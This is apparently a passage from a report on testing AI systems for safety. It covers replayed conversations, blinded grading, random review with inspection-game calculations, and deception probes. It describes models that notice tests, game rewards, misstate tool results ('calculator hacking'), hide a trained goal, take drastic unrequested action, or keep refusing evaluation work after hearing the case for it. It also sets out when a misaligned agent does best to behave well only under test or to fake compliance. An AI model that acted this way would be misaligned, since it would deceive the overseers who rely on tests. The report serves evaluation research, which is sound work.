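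| Tested model | Win rate before revision | Win rate after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

Even with these gains, strong models still recognise nearly all of these tests when asked. By the bound in the previous section, a win rate of 7% means that the distance *D* between the two sets of transcripts is at least 0.63. The results also depend heavily on the model. In a related experiment, unrevised tests fooled the small Claude Haiku 4.5 in 66% of pairs and Opus 4.7 in 3%.

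Revising a test to make it more realistic can move it away from its purpose. Ahlqvist and colleagues scored how closely each test kept to its scenario on a scale from 0 to 1, and for GPT-5.5 the score fell with revision from 0.88 to 0.73. Only about 9% of GPT-5.5's criticisms took the scenario's aim into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. Making Opus 4.8 the critic restored the score.

Using a different critic would also address the concern that the tested model helps to design its own test. To pass, the model could steer the revisions towards something it would recognise. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this but did not investigate it.

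Their other method runs the tested model inside the program that customers use, such as Claude Code, and intercepts its messages. In coding scenarios, this raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. For the other three models, the gain was not statistically significant.

They also re-created 50 real coding tasks from the user's first message. The better of the two methods still had a win rate below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, well short of AISI's 38% on ordinary tasks. The two studies used different transcripts and tools, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the view that newer models notice more.

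### Replaying real conversations

Replay avoids most of this work by starting from something that really happened. One form, called LURE, takes a real session in which an AI agent used tools and adds a test request at the end. Ivanov, one of its developers, reports that the results were indistinguishable from production data. The tester still has to write the last message, and any remaining cue that this is a test is likely to be in it.

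OpenAI's approach also leaves the user's last message unchanged. Three of its researchers described "production evaluations" in December 2025. A larger study the following year, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers pick a user's message at random, delete everything after it, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated search looks for unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, and graders count 20 known kinds. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the results.

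In the awareness measurements, GPT-5.2 wrote the replies and, in separate calls, judged them. Some of the comparison tests check for *reward hacking*, which means getting a good score without doing the task properly.

| Material | Judged to be a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
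| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The judge's balanced accuracy was about 97% on the conventional tests and 50% on the replays. The judge relied largely on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions. A stronger judge might still find a difference.

The replays also revealed faults. GPT-5.1 had introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. When the researchers later applied their search to a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found this fault, but this was a single success in hindsight, and the fault was fairly common.

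Forecasts for GPT-5.4 were mixed. These rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presents as fact what its reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

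Calculator hacking was forecast to fall sharply, but its rate tripled. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which engineers can correct. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

For prohibited content, replay predicted the direction of change more often than OpenAI's established tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Among 13 cases over three releases where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was right in 12 and the established tests were right in 7.

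Replay is likely to miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing it. Replay also tests only the next reply, and only in situations that users of an earlier model have already created. Hand-built scenarios are still needed for the rest, even though they contain cues that they are tests. OpenAI has since combined the two methods for long-running agents. It built adversarial tests from failures it had observed and aimed to match the length of real tasks.

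### When realism changes the temptation

Results are mixed on whether models behave worse when tests are harder to recognise. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in Sonnet 4.5's reward hacking. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that scores for worrying behaviour rose for three models and fell for GPT-5.5. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, which uses the same rewriting method as *StealthEval*, reports 12.82% more refusals after rewriting and, for Claude Opus 4.1, 29.11% less deception.

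This is partly because revision changes the situation as well as the cues. In the original tests, GPT-5.5's worst behaviour was taking drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it had clear evidence of wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and had nobody else to turn to. The realistic versions never combined those conditions. Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests in the original tests but went along with them when they came up gradually in routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. An assessor who used only the original tests would have overestimated the risk from GPT-5.5 and underestimated the risk from Sonnet 4.6.

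A subtler test may also hide the opportunity to misbehave so well that the system misses it. After *Petri 2.0*'s revisions, several models took less unrequested action, but staff who read the transcripts found that some had missed the opportunity. This is why step 6 records whether the system noticed it. Suppose a model notices the opportunity in all 100 runs of an obvious test and takes it in 10. In 100 runs of a subtler version, it notices the opportunity in 40 and takes it in 6. The overall rate has fallen from 10% to 6%, but the rate among runs in which the model noticed the opportunity has risen from 10% to 15%.

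### Blinding the people

Models do most of the grading, and people check a sample. In AISI's study, a model grader flagged a small share of runs as sabotage. People reviewed some of the flagged runs and judged all of those to be false alarms. Most of the flagged models had given reasonable grounds for doing the task imperfectly. Judgements like these leave room for bias. Suppose an old and a new model each commit 20 real offences in 1,000 runs, and 10 of each model's offences are borderline. If graders who hope to release the new model excuse five of its borderline offences, it will appear to commit a quarter fewer offences than the old one.

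A double-blind evaluation needs someone who does no grading to replace the names of models and conditions with random codes and keep the key. The graders then get a shuffled mix of transcripts from the new model, its predecessor and real use, with a few planted offences to check that the graders are paying attention. Afterwards, they guess which model wrote each transcript. If they are right about 70% of the time when choosing between two models, the blinding has failed.

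Removing names may not hide a model's developer from graders, because the format of the reasoning can also reveal it. Ahlqvist and colleagues' judges could read Sonnet 4.6's full reasoning, only summaries of Opus 4.8's, and sometimes none of GPT-5.5's. These differences also give graders a better chance of catching some models than others. To treat all models alike, graders could first score them without any reasoning, then score them again with it. The first round loses some information. When Williams and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their graders in one experiment, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, although the difference was not statistically significant.

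The people who train the system shouldn't see the items used in the final evaluation. OpenAI found that improving a model's results on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in production, so there is good reason to give developers some tests to work with. But a model tuned on those tests may improve more on them than it does elsewhere. A second set, drawn from the same incidents and withheld until the end, can show whether this has happened.

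Evaluators must write down the decision rules before anyone sees the results. The rules should specify the sample size, the grading instructions, how to treat runs in which the system recognised the test, and what result would delay a release. For example, a rule might require 30,000 replayed conversations and a delay if graders confirm a single serious offence. If there are no offences in *n* runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the offence rate is about 3/*n*, or roughly 1 in 10,000 for 30,000 runs.

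Small choices about how to count a model's awareness of being tested can change the result. Petri's simulator can go back and try another approach if the tested model becomes suspicious, so AISI measured awareness in the last attempt, in any attempt, and as an average over attempts. An evaluator who could choose the measure afterwards could report the last attempt, where awareness is generally lowest.

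Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts in advance, which did not prevent mistakes but let readers see how correcting them changed the results. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It later improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, the team found two errors in the comparison figures, both of which had favoured its method. Correcting them raised the p-value for beating OpenAI's established tests from 0.006 to 0.047. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this good if the method had no real advantage.) The team no longer calls this result confirmatory. Its main hypothesis, that replay forecasts beat the assumption that nothing changes, failed with a p-value of 0.66.

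### What blind testing costs

Replay uses people's conversations, so OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from users who allow their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, chats from business customers and chats with attached files. Each exclusion protects someone but makes the sample less representative, perhaps most of all for confidential work, where misconduct would do the most damage.

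Outsiders don't have recent private data, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for the private data. They still correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, so an outside assessor can learn something from WildChat.

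The revision method that Ahlqvist and colleagues tested costs about as much as letting the simulator take 235 turns per test instead of 30. The longer tests found more worrying behaviour but were less realistic. The researchers recommend longer tests for finding as much misconduct as possible, and revision when the assessor fears that a model is gaming the test.

Publishing test items spoils them, because later models train on what researchers publish. But keeping everything secret would prevent outsiders from checking the work. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and a few retired items and keep the items still in use private, though future models will still learn what to look for from the description of the method.

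The last drawback, which is harder to measure, is that blind tests deceive the system, and developers may later need it to believe them, for instance when they tell it that a situation is real. Some models already object to helping with this deception. When an AISI researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 to help alter transcripts so that models would mistake a test for real use, it refused, citing the integrity of evaluations, and agreed only after the researcher had written out why the work was important. A pre-release version of Opus 4.5 refused even after that explanation. Ivanov thinks it is acceptable if models end up always expecting tests, provided they can't tell which situations are tests. That would be fine if a model becomes more careful when it suspects a test, but dangerous if it concludes that nothing it does is real.

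### Realism against containment

A realistic test needs working tools, which can do harm. Williams and colleagues write that reconstructing every outside system a coding agent might interact with is often infeasible, while connecting an unreleased model to live systems risks the damage the test is meant to predict.

Their compromise is a model that simulates the tools. It can see what happened in the original session, run commands on a copy of the code from the right date, look up past tool responses, and read from network services without changing anything. They tried this on sessions from roughly 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. A judge based on GPT-5.4 mistook the simulation for the real session in 11.6% of pairs without these abilities and 49.5% with them. The team had tuned both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so a judge new to the simulator would be a stricter check.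 Read-only network access also carries some risk, since a request can leak confidential data in its address.

Even choosing a name involves a conflict between safety and realism. A web address reserved for examples, such as example.com, is safe but lets the system recognize the test. A plausible invented company may turn out to share its address with a real one, and if the isolation fails, as it did around OpenAI's agents in July 2026, the system will attack that real company.

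More realistic tests make this worse, because a system that can't recognise a test can't reliably tell when a target is real. The test's safety must therefore not depend on the system believing it is in a test. The barrier has to be in the network, outside the system's control, and the assessor should try to get through it before every run.

### The objection from needed information

*Understanding the Limitations of AI Evaluation* argues that blind testing will eventually fail for any valuable task. Current dates, live data and a project's history reveal that a situation is real, and a system needs the same information to do its work. Testers therefore can't leave it out, and if they fake it, the system can recognize the test from a single mistake. A misaligned system could then follow the cautious strategy from the previous section, which *Deployment Awareness* also describes, and misbehave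 only when confident that the situation is real.

Suppose, for illustration, that each detail in a simulation has a 2% chance of containing a mistake that never occurs in reality. Then 45% of tests with 40 details would be flawless, but only about one in 3,200 tests with 400 details would be. A system that checks 400 details and finds no mistakes therefore has strong evidence that the situation is real, so long tasks with many connections are the hardest to fake.

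Real tasks have flaws too, because real tools fail and real documents contradict each other. If each real detail has a 1% chance of a similar flaw, only 1.8% of real tasks are flawless, and a flawless one favours reality by about 58 to 1 instead of 3,200 to 1. A system that waited for a flawless task would pass up most real opportunities to misbehave, and 58 to 1 might not be enough for a cautious system if tests made up a large share of those opportunities. Testers can use this by copying the flaws of real systems, as OpenAI's tool simulator does when it reproduces failures from the original session.

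Replay partly solves this problem, because the details up to the last message are real and therefore consistent. The problem returns once the system starts to act. If it acts differently from its predecessor, it soon reaches situations that were never recorded, and the simulator has to invent what it finds.

Developers can also make real use look more like a test. A system that edits code in a sealed copy of a project, without live data or the current date, sees much the same thing in testing and in real use. The objection is right that this makes the system somewhat less useful, but many tasks don't need the missing information.

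The objection's central claim is a conjecture, and its proponents call proving it the main open question of their research. They also accept that some tasks may stay testable, such as those whose results are easy to verify or that give a system no reason to hide anything. Current models seem some way from the strategy they describe, since Ahlqvist and colleagues write that these models rarely appear to game their tests. The objection is weak for short tasks and routine conversations, given the evidence from replay. It is strongest for long, well-connected work in which a single harmful act would be worth waiting for, and a blind test alone isn't enough to establish safety in such work.

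## Randomised tests: how many, how often and how unpredictable

A system that waits for a safe moment to misbehave has to recognise that moment. Blind evaluations make this harder by disguising the test. Randomised tests also make it harder, because chance can decide which real episodes people review, when a test happens and what a test item contains. An episode here means one task or conversation from start to finish.

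### What chance can decide

Random review of real episodes avoids the problem of the system recognising tests. Overseers log the system's work and later choose episodes at random for reviewers to read. When the system acts, nothing distinguishes those episodes from the rest, so the distance *D* between tests and real use is zero. Random selection also stops reviewers from choosing episodes that look interesting or easy. But review comes after the act, so it can't prevent the first harm. It also covers only what the developer logs and allows people to read. If confidential work is exempt and the system can recognise such work, it can misbehave there without risk of review.

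Testing at random times keeps a system from behaving well during a test period and then changing once the period ends. HP's printers accepted other makers' ink cartridges during testing, then rejected them after a firmware update that HP had programmed to take effect several months later. A tester who kept checking at random times would have noticed the change. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) lists the HP case among those where a product defeated its evaluation.

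A random schedule can still be predictable. If overseers run one test a month on a random day and the test comes on the 3rd, the system can predict that it won't be tested again that month. If no test has come by the last day, it can predict one that day. A separate draw each day, with a 1 in 30 chance of a test, prevents both predictions because past tests then carry no information about the next one. However, daily draws sometimes leave long gaps. About 5% of the time, the next 90 days will contain no test, and overseers who add one because it feels overdue make the schedule predictable again.

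Random content stops a system from relying on what it remembers. Kovařík and colleagues point out that a model may recognise a public benchmark from its training or infer what it is from other material. Rewording an item leaves its answer the same, so a model that has memorised the answer may still produce it. Regenerating an item changes the facts but tests the same skill, for example by putting a different bug in a different program. A private pool contains unpublished items. Kovařík and colleagues suggest looking to "dark pool" datasets for ways to make tests resist leaks, but they expect useful benchmarks to leave more traces in public data.

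Assessors can use regenerated items to measure memorisation. Suppose a model solves 85% of 400 published items and 70% of 400 regenerated ones. The difference of 15 percentage points, with a sampling error of about 6 points either way, suggests memorisation only if the new items are no harder. The assessor can check their difficulty with people or with a model that predates the published set. If one language model writes all the new versions, its style may also become a cue.

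A private pool of test items becomes less useful as the items are reused. If each test draws 100 items at random from a pool of 2,000 and returns them afterwards, about 40% of the items in the eleventh test will have appeared before. The pool therefore needs regular new items, especially if the developer can see and keep the prompts.

The random numbers for the draw must also come from a machine the system can't access, because a system that can read the test schedule doesn't need to predict it. Overseers can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the random seed before the draw and the seed itself afterwards, which shows that they didn't change it in between. They could still have tried many seeds and kept one whose result they liked, so the draw should also depend on a number that nobody can know in advance, such as the result of a public lottery held after the fingerprint is published.

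### How many episodes to review

Suppose a fault occurs in a share *p* of episodes, and reviewers recognise it with probability *d* when they see it. The chance that *n* random episodes reveal at least one case is

1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*.

A 95% chance of catching a fault at least once requires about 3/(*pd*) episodes, where *p* is the fraction of episodes with the fault and *d* is the chance that reviewers catch it when it occurs. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 episodes therefore requires about 3,000 episodes with perfect reviewers, and about 3,750 if they catch 80% of cases.

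| Fault occurs once in | Perfect reviewers | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 episodes | 3,000 | 3,750 | 6,000 |
| 10,000 episodes | 30,000 | 37,500 | 60,000 |
| 100,000 episodes | 300,000 | 375,000 | 600,000 |
| 1,000,000 episodes | 3,000,000 | 3,750,000 | 6,000,000 |

At ten minutes per episode, reading 3,000 episodes takes 500 hours, and reading three million takes 500,000 hours, or well over 200 years of one person's full-time work. People can't read enough episodes on their own to check for rare faults, so they need an automated reader to go through most of them, and its detection rate then matters as much as theirs.

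The overseers have to measure *d* by planting known faults among the episodes. If reviewers find 40 of 50, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. If *d* is really 67%, the sample has to grow from 3,750 to about 4,500. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of fault the overseers planted.

Sampling the episodes where a fault is most likely can reduce the amount of review needed far more than using better reviewers. Suppose a fault can occur only when the system finds a password, which happens in 1% of episodes. If the fault occurs in 1 in 100,000 episodes overall, it occurs in 1 in 1,000 of the episodes with a password. Reviewing 3,000 of those is then about as likely to find it as reviewing 300,000 episodes drawn at random from the full set. If the guess about passwords is wrong, this sample could miss the fault, so part of the sample should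 still come from the other episodes.

The formula assumes that the draws are independent. Suppose a developer picks 300 customers at random and reads ten episodes from each. If the fault depends on something about the customer, those 3,000 episodes may be little more informative than 300 drawn independently. It is safer to draw episodes individually from the whole log and spread them over the whole period of use.

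### How often to review

So far, the system has behaved the same whatever the review rate. A strategic system might respond to the rate, and economists study this situation as an inspection game. Let *g* be what the system gains from misconduct that nobody detects, and *L* what it loses if the overseers catch it. They review a share *a* of episodes and recognise misconduct with probability *d*. The expected payoff from misconduct is

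(1 − *ad*)*g* − *adL*,

which is negative when

*ad* > *g*/(*g* + *L*).

With *g* = 1, *L* = 9 and *d* = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.1, so the overseers must review more than 20% of episodes. If the loss rises to 99, the threshold falls to 2%. If the loss stays at 9 and reviewers catch only 10% of the misconduct they see, the system loses nothing on average by misbehaving, even when every episode is reviewed.

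Checking every episode with a weak reader can deter more misconduct than checking a few episodes carefully. An automated reader that covers every episode and catches 15% of misconduct gives *ad* = 0.15, while people who read a fifth of the episodes and catch half the misconduct in them give 0.1. But a system that knows the reader's weaknesses will choose misconduct that the reader tends to miss, so the relevant *d* is the detection rate for that kind of misconduct, which may be far below the average.

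Overseers also have to keep reviewing after the threat of review has stopped misconduct. Suppose each review costs them *c*, each act of misconduct they catch saves them *H*, and a review catches misconduct with probability *d*. If the system never misbehaves, reviews are a waste and the overseers are tempted to stop, which makes misconduct worthwhile again. If neither side can commit to a strategy, then in equilibrium the overseers review just often enough for misconduct to break even, and the system misbehaves with probability *c*/(*dH*), which makes reviews break even too. With *c* = 1, *H* = 100 and *d* = 0.5, the system misbehaves in 2% of episodes. A heavier penalty then reduces the number of reviews but not the misconduct rate. Overseers who bind themselves to a review rate slightly above the break-even rate of 20% can bring misconduct to zero, so they should commit to a fixed rate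 and maintain it even in months when they find no misconduct.

This assumes that the system responds to expected loss, and it may not. Reviewing more episodes won't deter a fault that comes from training, like GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, but it will help the developer find and correct it. A system that cares only about the current task, or expects its developer to replace it soon anyway, may have almost nothing to lose. If one act is worth 1,000 to the system and being caught means a loss of 9, *ad* has to exceed 99% to deter it.

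Deterrence also depends on what the system believes about *a* and *d*. The agents in the July 2026 incident spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI did not run. A real check that a system does not know about cannot deter it, though it can still catch misconduct. Overseers who want deterrence should therefore make the review rate known and keep secret which cases will be drawn.

### When the system can't tell a test from the real task

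The inspection game relies on overseers being able to impose a penalty. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) examines what tests can achieve when overseers cannot do this and can only decide whether to release the system.

In their model, an overseer faces an agent that may be aligned or misaligned. Once released, the agent takes either a good action or a bad one. The overseer gains *G* from the good action and loses 1 from the bad one. A misaligned agent gains *R* from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. Both sides get 0 if the overseer doesn't release the agent, so a misaligned agent would rather stay unreleased than take the good action.

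The overseer first runs *N* tests that look exactly like the real task, and the agent forgets each one before the next. It knows the rules of the game but not where in the sequence it is. It therefore can't behave differently in tests, and all it can choose is the probability *p* of taking the good action each time. If the overseer releases only an agent that takes the good action in every test, a misaligned agent's expected payoff is

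*p*^*N* (*R* − (*R* + 1)*p*).

The first factor is the chance of passing, and the second is what the agent expects after release. An agent that always takes the bad action never gets out, while one that always takes the good action gets out and gains nothing it wants. Its best choice lies in between:

*p* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1).

This has two consequences. A misaligned agent sometimes exposes itself in a test, which Chen and colleagues call screening, and one that passes still behaves well part of the time, which they call disciplining. When *R* = 9 and there is one test, the agent chooses *p* = 0.45, so it passes 45% of the time and takes the good action after release with the same probability. With ten tests, it raises *p* to 0.82 but passes all ten only 13% of the time, and with 30 tests it passes them all 1.6% of the time. It never raises *p* above 0.9, because release would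 then be worth less to it than not being released, so a long enough series of tests almost always exposes it.

When *R* is greater than 1/*G*, the overseer does better in the model if, instead of screening, it releases any agent whose share of good actions in the tests reaches a cutoff just below *R*/(*R* + 1). With many tests, a misaligned agent with *R* = 9 then behaves well about 90% of the time to secure its release. This policy makes sense only where a bad action is tolerable. If a bad action does 1,000 times as much damage as a good action does good, *G* is 0.001 and *R* would have to exceed 1,000.

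Developers can wipe an agent's memory by starting a fresh copy of the model for each task. This fails if the agent keeps notes between tasks or if copies exchange messages, as they did in July. Chen and colleagues add that repeatedly running a system with altered memories may be unethical if AI systems turn out to have welfare.

An overseer who can't erase the agent's memory can randomise the number of tests instead. Suppose the overseer draws a number from 0 to 99 and promises to release the agent after that many tests if it has behaved well in all of them. When *R* is at most 1/*G*, a misaligned agent's best strategy is to take the bad action the first time it acts, so it does damage only if the draw was 0, which happens 1% of the time. But keeping the promise means releasing an untested agent whenever the draw is 0. Screening with erased memory still works if the overseer can't commit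 to this, but Chen and colleagues prove that no random number of tests then improves on deciding without any.

### When the system has clues

The agent in this model can't tell tests from real use at all, which is unrealistic. Chen and colleagues therefore let it see imperfect clues about whether it is being tested. They prove that enough tests still expose a misaligned agent if every clue it might see in real use also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability.

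The number of tests needed can be very large. Suppose the agent with *R* = 9 correctly identifies 99% of tests and 90% of real tasks. By their formula, about 3,000 tests are needed to reduce its chance of passing to 1.3%, whereas 30 tests did nearly as well when the agent had no clues. Improving a test's disguise can therefore help more than running it many more times.

Kovařík and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an imaginary coding assistant. A company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and would plant security holes in its code. It runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant if none reveals a hole, after which customers use it 10,000 times. If a misaligned assistant planted holes at a fixed rate of 1%, a clean record would cut the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But a strategic assistant that can't recognise tests would choose a rate of about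 0.1%. It would then have a 37% chance of passing every test and, if released, would plant about ten holes. A clean record would therefore lower the company's estimate of misalignment only from 50% to 27%.

The 37% figure is sensitive to the assumption that a misaligned assistant is exactly indifferent between writing secure code and staying unreleased. If planting a hole is worth 1 to the assistant and each secure answer is worth −0.01, the same formula has it planting holes at a rate of 1.1%, with a chance of passing below 1 in 50,000. If each secure answer is instead worth 0.01, the assistant never plants a hole. Nobody can measure a model's preferences this precisely, so the example shows how a safety argument can fail but doesn't give a usable estimate of risk.

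Kovařík and colleagues also consider a "smoking gun", an observation that can occur only in real use or only in a test. An earlier example had such a feature in 1% of real tasks and in no test. In the coding example, if the company runs at least 99 tests, a misaligned assistant's best strategy is to wait for such a feature, and running more tests doesn't change this. In Chen and colleagues' model, where the agent dislikes behaving well, a long series of tests no longer exposes the agent if more than 1/(*R* + 1) of real tasks have such a feature, or 10% for *R* = 9.

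Test designers should look for features of real use that never appear in their tests and add them to at least a few. Random review of real episodes doesn't need this step, because anything that appears in real use can also appear in the sample, unless the developer has excluded it from review.

### Audits of people

Field studies of corruption among officials show how people respond to a higher chance of inspection. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages about to build roads with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Olken picked some subdistricts at random, and before construction began, a member of the research team told the villages there that auditors would certainly come.

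To measure theft, engineers dug holes in the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with what each village claimed to have spent. The share of road spending that was missing was 27.7% in villages without the audit threat and 19.2% in villages with it. The difference narrowly misses significance at the usual 5% level for roads alone, but is significant when smaller works such as culverts are included.

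Making audits 25 times as likely therefore reduced missing spending by less than a third. In terms of the inspection game, this is probably because the audit probability *a* rose to 1 while detection and punishment remained weak. Auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly missing receipts and skipped procedures, which seldom prove theft. The reduction was largest where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose.

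Some of the misconduct may also have changed form. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, compared with an average of 30% for all households. The auditors did not check who got the jobs. The evidence leans towards favouritism, though Olken also considers whether officials hired relatives because they worked better.

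Olken's villages knew that auditors were coming, so the experiment tests how often to inspect, not the effect of surprise. Brazil's audit programme is closer to a randomised test. Since 2003, a federal agency has drawn municipalities in a public lottery and audited how they spend federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, count 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities by February 2015. The projects to inspect are chosen by a second draw, and auditors may not add others on their own initiative.

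The lottery picked some places more than once, so Avis and colleagues could compare municipalities facing their first audit with those audited before. Corruption was about 8% lower in the places with a previous audit. Both groups had the same chance of being audited, so the difference comes from the effects of the earlier audit. They think mayors didn't know how likely future audits were and learned from experience. Consistent with this, having one more audited neighbour lowered corruption by 7.5% in places with local media, where mayors were most likely to hear about it. Using a model, they estimate that fear of legal consequences accounts for 72% of the overall reduction.

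In May 2009, in an experiment within the same programme, the agency told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit risk and rent extraction*, estimate that the announcement raised the annual risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points and lowered the share of purchasing processes with evidence of corruption by about 15 percentage points. They found no sign that it improved the quality of health care.

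None of these studies isolates the value of unpredictability. Avis and colleagues contrast Brazil, where politicians can't anticipate the audit lottery, with Puerto Rico, where audit reports published just before an election reduced corruption only briefly. But the two places differ in many other ways.

Findings about mayors are hard to apply to AI systems. A mayor fears prison, disgrace or losing an election, whereas a model has only whatever aversion to being caught its training has given it. Mayors also learned the risk of an audit over years. A model that starts each task afresh can't learn from its last audit, so it can learn the review rate only from training or its instructions. Unlike the mayors' auditors, overseers of AI can run the same model through the same situation thousands of times, and a single proven offence is evidence about every copy. The shift towards hiring relatives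 seems the most transferable finding, because it requires only that those being audited know what the auditors check.

### Where a fair draw doesn't help

Drawing tests at random hides which item comes next, but not that the item is a test. If all 5,000 items in a pool use the same placeholder web address, a system can behave well whenever it sees that address. Security companies face this problem with honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract viruses. Some viruses check for signs of a decoy before they attack, and the companies respond by building better decoys. A randomised pool therefore needs the same realism checks as any blind test.

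Random review is also poorly suited to misconduct that happens once. If overseers review 20% of episodes and recognise half the misconduct they see, a single act has a 90% chance of escaping them, and if they do catch it, the damage has already been done. The threat of a penalty may not deter the act either. For example, if a system copies itself to a computer outside its developer's control, the developer may no longer be able to penalise it. For the few actions that could do irreversible harm, overseers need to check every case before the action takes effect.

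The hardest limit on testing is misconduct that reviewers can't recognise. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping an object, and it learned to fool them by only appearing to grasp it. In their coding example, they give the assistant an extra option, "pretend", which serves its aims as well as possible without any risk of detection. With this option, a misaligned assistant never truly complies, and the company can't tell pretence from compliance however many tests it runs.

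An average detection rate can hide whether reviewers miss faults at random or all miss the same ones. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of planted faults. If each misses a random fifth, a second independent reviewer raises the rate to 96%. But if they all catch every obvious fault and miss every subtle one, a second reviewer adds nothing, and a system that has learned this will commit only subtle faults. More episodes won't help either, because the reviewers need evidence that the transcript doesn't contain.

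## Interpretability probes: reading a system's internal activations

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in its answers about physics and to deny having a hidden goal. The model kept denying it under aggressive questioning and confessed only when the questioner gave a password. Someone who read only the questioning before the password would have found no evidence of the goal.

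FAR.AI describes the experiment in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025) and argues that reading activations can help in such cases. A model could learn to answer "no" to "Are you misaligned?" as a reflex. But a model that deceives only when it expects to get away with it, and keeps its story consistent, probably has to represent both the truth and that it is hiding the truth. A deception probe is meant to detect that representation.

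### How to make a linear probe

The assessor begins by choosing a property and defining it precisely enough to label examples. "Deception" alone is too vague. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AISI, counts a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it is false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on detecting strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A model that lies because a user told it to may have no strategy, and a model can mislead without lying by leaving something out.

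Next, the assessor collects examples with and without the property that are otherwise as similar as possible. Many researchers follow a recipe from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025), which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) explains. The researchers instruct the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. In both cases, they insert the same statement as the model's answer, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe can't learn to recognise true and false sentences instead of the intention behind them.

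The wording of the two instructions affects a probe's performance more than any other part of this recipe. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts.

While the model processes the examples, software records its activations at one layer. Most probes use the residual stream, a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token and updates at every layer. In Gemma 3 27B, the list has 5,376 numbers. The first layers encode little more than the current word, and the last ones mostly encode the next word, so assessors usually try layers in between.

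The assessor then fits a weight for each number in the list. If *x*ⱼ is the list for token *j*, *n* is the number of tokens, **w** is the list of weights and *b* is a constant, the score is

*s* = σ(*b* + (1/*n*) Σ **w** · *x*ⱼ), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*).

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Logistic regression, a standard method, chooses **w** and *b* so that the scores are close to 1 for deceptive examples and close to 0 for honest ones. It also penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to memorise its examples. If each token had only two numbers, with averages of 1.5 and 0.5, then weights of 2 and −1 and *b* = −1 would give a sum of 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and a score of 0.82.

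To turn the score into an alarm, the assessor runs the probe on ordinary traffic, where the property should be rare, and sets a threshold that flags a tolerable share, often 1%. This takes a lot of traffic, because with 1,000 conversations only ten lie above the threshold, and the actual false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Researchers often use Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, in place of real traffic. A threshold set on Alpaca may produce many more false alarms than expected in a product whose users write a lot of fiction.

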